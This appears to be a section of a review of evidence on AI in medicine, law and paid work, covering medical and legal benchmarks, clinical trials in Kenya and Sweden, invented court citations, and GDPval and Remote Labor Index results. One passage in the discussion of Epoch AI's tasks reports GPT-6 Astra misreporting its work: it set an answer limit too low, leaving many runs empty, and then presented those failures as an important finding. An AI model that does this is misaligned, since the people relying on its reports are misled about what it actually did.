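Administrative work was harder still. On CHI-Bench, which covers tasks such as getting a US insurer to approve a treatment, no model completed more than 25.3% of attempts. This does not fit the common expectation that AI will take over paperwork before clinical work. But the tasks require an agent to follow a long handbook through many stages, and a clinic could still use a model to draft individual documents.

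### Why good models did not help the public

None of the five benchmarks that Nie and colleagues kept tests how well AI helps patients. The best evidence on that comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Between August and October 2024, the team gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

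Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might mention. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios without a human user, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People with and without a model did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most in both groups chose wrongly.

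The conversations show where the correct answers were lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss happened because participants did not tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and participants supplied more later in only seven of those. Patients may also leave things out when they talk to doctors, because they don't know which symptoms matter, but doctors learn to ask about them.

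The second loss was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

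The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is dangerous bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so better communication alone would not have made them reliable.

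Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal these problems. In several cases a model scored over 80% on related exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "preformulation gap". Benchmarks usually begin after someone has turned a patient's story into a clear clinical description, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

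Participants were acting, so they had no real symptoms to describe and no real reason to worry. The models are also more than two years old. GPT-5.5 Instant has a better record of asking for missing information, which should reduce the first loss if OpenAI's results carry over to real conversations. It is less clear that better answers would reduce the second loss, which depends on what people do with the answers.

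No known study has repeated the experiment with human users and current models. The closest is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which tested newer models without human users. It re-examined a report that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of many emergencies. Across five models from early 2026, accuracy rose from 63.6% with exam-style instructions to 70.1% when the messages read as if a patient had written them. This suggests that an artificial format can make a model look worse as well as better. The test cannot show whether people would have followed the advice.

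### Clinicians with and without AI

Early studies found that using AI did not guarantee a benefit for clinicians, even though they should be better than the public at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Bean and colleagues describe one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed cases only slightly better with a language model. In both, AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

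The strongest evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda randomly gave half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025.

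AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red message marks a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may reject the advice. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic the patient did not need.

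At first, clinicians often ignored good advice. After a month, those with AI Consult were leaving almost as many serious problems uncorrected as colleagues whose alerts Penda had hidden. Penda then coached clinicians, showed them how they compared with their peers and praised those who used the tool well. Clinicians acted on more of the red alerts after that.

To measure the effect on care, 108 doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

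These are large improvements for a tool that responds in seconds. However, the reviewers saw only the records, so they could not always tell whether the care was better or just better documented. OpenAI also funded the study, and some of its staff helped write it. When Penda phoned patients about eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the questions.

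Some of the same researchers then joined a trial designed to measure patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial again randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not gone away.

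Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the AI group had slightly more failures before the adjustment.

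The two results can favor different groups if the groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. Suppose that at a clinic with sicker patients, treatment fails for 27 of the 900 patients seen by clinicians with AI (3%) and 4 of the 100 seen by clinicians without it (4%). At a second clinic, treatment fails for 1 of 100 patients in the AI group (1%) and 18 of 900 in the other group (2%). The AI group does better at both clinics but has a higher failure rate overall, 2.8% against 2.2%. The real trial had similar imbalances. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

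The adjusted result is therefore fairer, but it was not statistically significant. The odds of failure could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher with AI. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Bilal Mateen, who helped lead the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

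The trial did confirm that clinicians' records improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. But correct antibiotic use for fever did not change, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. The model cost four cents per patient, and clinics saved 15 cents per patient on antibiotics.

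Both studies used GPT-4o, so neither tests current models. A better model might catch more errors, but Penda's experience suggests that clinicians would also have to act on what it caught. Clinicians in the trial received no extra incentives to do so, unlike those in the second part of the 2025 study. Penda's care was already better organised than care at many clinics, which left less room for improvement.

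### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has a clearer benefit in breast screening, though it uses a different kind of system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every scan. According to Lund University, software in the AI group estimated the risk of cancer from each scan, sent the scan to one or two radiologists, and marked anything suspicious.

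Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer in each group got a correct negative result, so the extra detection did not come from more false alarms. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and the earlier screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93 (HealthDay, 2026). The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. The trial did not show that fewer women died.

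Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the software was Transpara, a specialised imaging system. It is not a frontier language model and cannot interview a patient or suggest a treatment. Its success, like AlphaFold's, is weak evidence about whether general models are improving.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

A tool that is usually right can still cause harm if clinicians stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice because it came from a machine. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

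Clinicians more often failed to follow good advice than followed bad advice. The experts considered about 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of alerts completely and rejected 23.2% outright. The experts thought 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified. At most 82 of those involved advice the experts rated neutral or worse, so the great majority concerned good advice. This doesn't rule out automation bias, which might grow as clinicians come to trust the tool.

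Clinicians might also lose skills that they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, provides the best-known measurement. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began to use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

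A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The study also involved another specialised imaging system, and doctors may respond differently to a language model that gives reasons for its advice.

The first Penda study found a hint of the opposite effect. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which AI Consult's initial response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. They may have learned better medicine, or only which details to include in their notes to avoid a red response. Reviewing their work during a period without the tool would help to show which.

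### How far general models have spread

The public has started using general models for health questions much faster than researchers have gathered evidence about that use. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It also says that the share of health replies with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months in 2026. With so many users, even a low error rate would affect many people, and the error figure does not count correct replies that people misunderstand.

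Clinicians can also get a general model easily. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that verified doctors, pharmacists and some other professionals in the United States can use ChatGPT for Clinicians for free, for work such as writing notes and reviewing research. But clinicians don't always use the tools they have. When they had to open an early version of Penda's AI Consult themselves, they used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

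It is harder to tell how far hospitals and regulators have gone, because individual clinicians can use a chatbot that their hospital hasn't adopted. At Penda, though, a general model became part of routine care, and Kenya's Ministry of Health and Digital Health Agency approved the 2025 study. They were approving research on a tool that left every decision to a clinician, which is a much smaller step than letting a model treat patients alone. Mateen is now working to bring the tool to other countries. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, so someone must keep checking it after it enters use.

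## Law

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its most widely publicised claim about the model was that it had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for a US law licence. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reported that this figure seems to come from an unsuitable comparison with February candidates in Illinois, most of whom had already failed in July. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile against July candidates and about the 62nd against first-time candidates. Compared with candidates who passed, it was slightly below the middle overall and only at the 15th percentile on the essays.

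GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400 in all these comparisons. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice part of the score but questioned how the essays were graded. The exam is also a poor measure of legal work, because it covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and because answering multiple-choice questions is not part of legal practice.

### Comparisons with lawyers

In 2025 several studies gave lawyers and AI the same practical tasks. In February, the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI products with lawyers on work that law firms had contributed. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that one product, Harvey Assistant, beat the lawyers on four tasks and matched them at building chronologies. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that lawyers were better at marking up contracts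 and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. The vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from most of its tasks after Vals AI had written the report, so the published results may overstate how well the products perform.

AI tools also did at least as well as lawyers in a contract-drafting study that September. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

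In October, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested legal research by putting 200 questions about US law to practising lawyers, three specialised products and ChatGPT. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and the AI tools outscored the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* notes that most questions seemed to have a single answer that a lawyer could find in under an hour. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

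By late 2025, then, AI could match lawyers on many short, well-defined tasks. The main legal benchmarks of 2026 are much harder, but they have no human baseline, so they do not show whether AI has caught up on longer work. (OpenAI's broader GDPval test includes lawyers among its occupations.)

### Complete answers and complete documents

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practising US attorneys. Models can search the web and court opinions for up to three hours. Each question has about nine criteria, and a model passes only if its answer meets all of them and every source it cites checks out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 42.9% of questions while earning 85.4% of the available points.

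The AI model GPT-5.4 graded the answers. To check its grading, three attorneys scored a sample of 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority verdict 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time.

On average, the models missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. They did worst in family law and struggled to reconcile conflicting authorities. They also depended heavily on their research tools. Without these tools, Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of questions, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law rather than remembering it.

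Newer models have done better. On November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard with 55.77%, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Opus 5, both at 55.29%. According to *Thomson* (2026), these scores use only the 208 held-out questions, so Gemini's lead is one question. The earlier 42.9% came from a different question set, so the size of the rise is only approximate.

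Harvey, which makes legal AI software, has a benchmark for longer legal tasks. Its private test set contains 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. In a public example, an agent reviews the contracts of a company that is about to be sold, looks for clauses that the sale would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. That task has 57 criteria covering nine planted legal issues, according to ClawdBytes (2026). Harvey gives no partial credit, arguing that a report missing two of ten risks could change the economics of the deal.

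In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a run of this benchmark from November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. A model that meets 96.3% of criteria would miss about two of the 57 in the contract review. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses different AI judges and gives no credit for a document with a serious invented claim. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 has the top score, 20.8%. The general model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%, which suggests adapting a model to law may still help.

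The best evidence of progress comes from comparing GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, under the same conditions. The newer model completed 16.3% of tasks in Vals AI's test, up from 7.1%, and 15.0% in Artificial Analysis's, up from 8.6%. But the share of criteria missed in Artificial Analysis's test fell only from 9.4% to 6.2%. Missing a single criterion fails a task, so a model that misses a third fewer criteria can complete nearly twice as many tasks.

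Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* reported a top score of 7.1% in May, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported 14.2% in July. These earlier scores are less useful for judging the trend because the tasks and grading methods have since changed.

### Why legal work is hard to score

Legal advice is harder to grade than a mathematical proof, which a proof checker can verify, because two good lawyers can advise a client differently for sound reasons. Drozdov and colleagues therefore used only questions with objective answers, which excluded negotiation, strategy and much of the work of advising clients. Even so, their attorneys disagreed on about one in six criteria.

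Confidentiality is another obstacle, because real client files would make the most realistic tests but lawyers cannot simply share them. The attorneys instead invented the facts for Legal Research Bench and spent about four hours writing and reviewing each question.

One of those questions shows how a rubric score can differ from a supervising lawyer's verdict. A Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers for 60 months, at $2,200 a month each, from a finance company that bought them from the manufacturer. Both trailers break down after four months. The manufacturer then goes bankrupt and the haulage company stops paying, although the lease makes its payments "absolute and unconditional". Can the haulage company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the faulty trailers? About $238,000 in future payments depends on the answer.

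| Model | Result on the rubric | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Met all 12 criteria | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed one criterion | Eight, all valid |
| Grok 4.3 | Earned 76% of the points | Three |

All three answers failed the benchmark. Kimi's was the best by the criteria alone, but a supervising lawyer would probably prefer Claude's. The lawyer could read Claude's eight sources, confirm the reasoning and perhaps notice the missing point. The lawyer would have to redo the research to check Kimi's answer. Claude's answer would be worse only if the missing point changed the advice.

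Artificial Analysis now checks for invented content when scoring its legal benchmark, because Harvey's studies found that such content strongly affected which documents legal professionals preferred. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the benchmark's criteria, more than Astra for Law's 94.4%, but it averaged 1.68 serious invented claims per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. Muse Spark 1.3's final score was 8.9%, less than half of Astra for Law's.

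Other mistakes are harder to detect because the writing looks normal and the cited cases are real. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Harvey's research on AI-written briefs. In that research, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

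A supervising lawyer can also accept work that would fail a benchmark. In the contract-drafting study, only 6% of 72 surveyed lawyers who used AI required perfect accuracy, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. They could check and correct a draft before using it. When asked what would make them use AI more, 35% said easier checking, the most common answer, and 21% said better accuracy. A document that fails Harvey's benchmark may therefore still save a lawyer time if finding its mistakes is quicker than writing it from scratch.

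### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI then led *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a trial of two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and uses them to write its answers. The 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two with each tool and two without AI, and the researchers randomised which tasks went with which tool.

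Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved quality in four of six legal tasks, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). In five of the tasks, Vincent AI raised productivity by 38–115% and o1-preview by 34–140%. If a 140% gain came entirely from speed, an hour's work would take 25 minutes.

The tools differed more in how much invented content they produced. AI World (2026) reports that students using Vincent AI submitted about as much of it as students working without AI, while those using o1-preview submitted more. This suggests that a tool that draws on real sources can make lawyers faster without making their work less truthful, although o1-preview is now an old model.

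Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he worried most about cognitive decline, the legal counterpart of doctors losing skills they no longer practise. He and three colleagues studied this risk in another trial, with about 100 second- and third-year law students, and published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and using it in the early stages did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

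That is encouraging, but a single experiment cannot show what happens to lawyers who rely on AI for years. All three trials also involved students. Experienced lawyers might gain less because they already work quickly, or more because they can spot a bad answer sooner, but no known trial has tested this with practising lawyers.

### Use by lawyers

Lawyers have adopted AI quickly, at least as individuals. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey that summer, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they do not measure how much legal work it does. Comparable figures for judges and court staff are harder to find.

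AI companies now treat law as a separate market. OpenAI has set up a legal business, and Anthropic has partnered with established suppliers such as Thomson Reuters, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*.

### Invented citations in court

In the best-known failure of legal AI, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. After the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

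Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began tracking such cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Stanford CIS). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by November 23. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

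The growing total does not show that models are getting worse. The total is cumulative, so it never falls unless someone removes cases, and the number of new cases depends on how many people use AI and how often courts catch the mistakes. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 2% contain a fake citation. If they file 100,000 the next year and 0.5% do, the number of bad filings rises from 200 to 500, even though each filing is only a quarter as likely to contain a fake citation.

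The number of new cases involving invented citations has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and does not consider invented citations a major problem overall. The decline is probably real, but the latest figures may be too low. Since the end of 2025, the database has grown by about 230 more cases than these figures add up to, probably because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Lawyers may also have become more careful, which would reduce the count even if the models had not improved.

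Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which researchers gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same set of about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations in the responses. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the rate of invented citations later rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025.

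Newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, which gives lawyers more to check. If errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one fake at GPT-5.1's rate, and a filing with twenty would have about a 74% chance. A lawyer who files such a document without checking it risks a sanction even if most of the citations are real.

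Fake citations are easy to catch because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool for this and lets developers check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The tool cannot check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, so someone still has to read the case.

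## Why test scores and results at work differ

A model can look close to expert on one test of paid work and fail almost all of another. In 2025, professionals preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's in 39% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Economists have so far found little effect of AI on total US economic output.

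### Three tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyers, editors and estate agents. Each task has a request, often some files, and a professional's finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared that work with a model's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where its work was judged as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached about 74%.

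The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

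Claude Fable 5 has since raised the best score to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's first published score, in July 2026, was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The newer models had better tools and a second agent to criticise their work, so the rise does not come from the models alone.

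Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers gave agents three tasks from his job, and they failed all three. The larger Epoch Automation Reports followed in October, with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders used the standards that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In a later round, neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

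### Why the scores are so far apart

Epoch AI's 65% is a form of partial credit. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted the same work, every task would have needed revision or a fresh attempt. The leading AI systems would have scored zero if the tasks had been graded by acceptance, as on the Remote Labor Index. But Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the score will understate progress.

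GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI's work with a professional's, but by different standards. A GDPval expert chooses the better piece of work, so a model can lose even when a client would happily use its work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. These experts rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so less than a fifth of its work was unfit for use, assuming the rest was usable.

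GPT-5 would therefore probably have scored higher on GDPval if the experts had judged whether a client would accept its work. So strict grading is unlikely to explain most of its low score on the Remote Labor Index, and the work itself is a better explanation. The median GDPval task calls for one finished file. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need a 3D model, several images of it and a floor plan, all of which must show the same house. Agents often failed to make such files match. In an analysis of about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete work in 36% (one agent delivered eight seconds of video to a client who wanted eight minutes) and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults.

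The projects also include far more visual and audio work than most AI benchmarks do. Agents did best at tasks such as sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts. A company that mostly needs reports could get much more from the same model than one that needs architectural drawings.

Tests and work also differ in how much a model must find out for itself. GDPval supplies the relevant files and detailed instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch AI's tasks require models to gather more of the context themselves and to notice when something has gone wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models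 it was testing.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out work that depends on talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes tutoring and project management, so a perfect score on it would not show that AI could replace a whole freelance workforce.

### Errors, checking and cost

As in scientific work, small errors add up. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time completes only about 60% of its jobs (0.95¹⁰) if the errors are independent and no one corrects them. With the same average accuracy per step, it can complete many more if the errors cluster in a few jobs. For example, an agent that misread 5% of its briefs, got every step of those jobs wrong and made no errors in the rest would complete 95%.

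Now suppose a reviewer checks each step before the next one begins, and finds and fixes four out of five errors. Each step ends up right 99% of the time, so about 90% of jobs succeed even if the errors are independent. If a person needs an hour to do a step, 15 minutes to check one and an hour to fix an error, the reviewer spends about 2.9 hours on a job that would have taken ten. If checking took 50 minutes a step, the reviewer would spend about 8.7 hours, and most of the saving would disappear.

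GDPval provides real figures for this trade-off. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes on each of its 220 tasks, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, at about four and a half minutes. But experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total time if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task themselves if it is not good enough. The first row below gives their result for GPT-5, and the others use the same times with higher acceptance rates.

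| Share of the model's work that the expert accepts | Minutes spent redoing rejected work | Total minutes, including the model's time and checking | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 246 | 360 | 1.12 times |
| 74% | 105 | 219 | 1.85 times |
| 100% | 0 | 113 | 3.6 times |

With GPT-4o, whose work won only 12.5% of comparisons, the process was slower than having the expert do everything. Even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if checking still took 109 minutes. These estimates of the speedup may be too low, because an expert can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and gets quicker at checking with practice. They also leave out the harm from serious mistakes that the expert misses, which could outweigh the time saved in fields such as medicine.

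AI can do some of the checking. In the latest Remote Labor Index tests, a critic agent opened each submission, compared it with the brief and sent it back for changes until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results, but it also cost more. The limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, while the median project had cost a human client $200. If every project had used the full $150, each successful one would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The true cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but someone would still have to check which ones were acceptable.

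An AI judge was not reliable enough to evaluate the projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right software to notice these flaws.

The ten-step example suggests that longer jobs should fail more often. As expected, models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to how many of its steps are difficult for AI. A skilled musician can quickly transcribe music that current models can't, and a model may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software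 tasks, therefore may not apply to other kinds of work.

### Freelancers and employees

Randomised trials in clinics and with law students have measured how AI changes particular tasks. Data from freelance markets can show whether clients then buy less human work. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026, across more than two million contracts. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared.

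In the most exposed categories, freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This may be because AI helps less experienced people produce work closer to an expert's, so clients see less reason to pay for experience.

AI could reduce demand for freelancers without completing whole projects, because clients can use it for the easier parts or skip a small job they would once have paid for. But ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the study has to compare work that is more exposed to AI with work that is less exposed. Anything else that affected the two kinds of work differently after 2022, such as the end of the pandemic, could distort the result.

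OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, gives a more favourable picture. It found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from this message, and AI-related projects may have been larger anyway. Still, the two studies are compatible, because demand can fall for translators and copywriters while rising for people who build AI tools.

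*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the US Federal Reserve, is the best summary for employment as a whole. They found that the effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and its successors.

### Productivity across the economy

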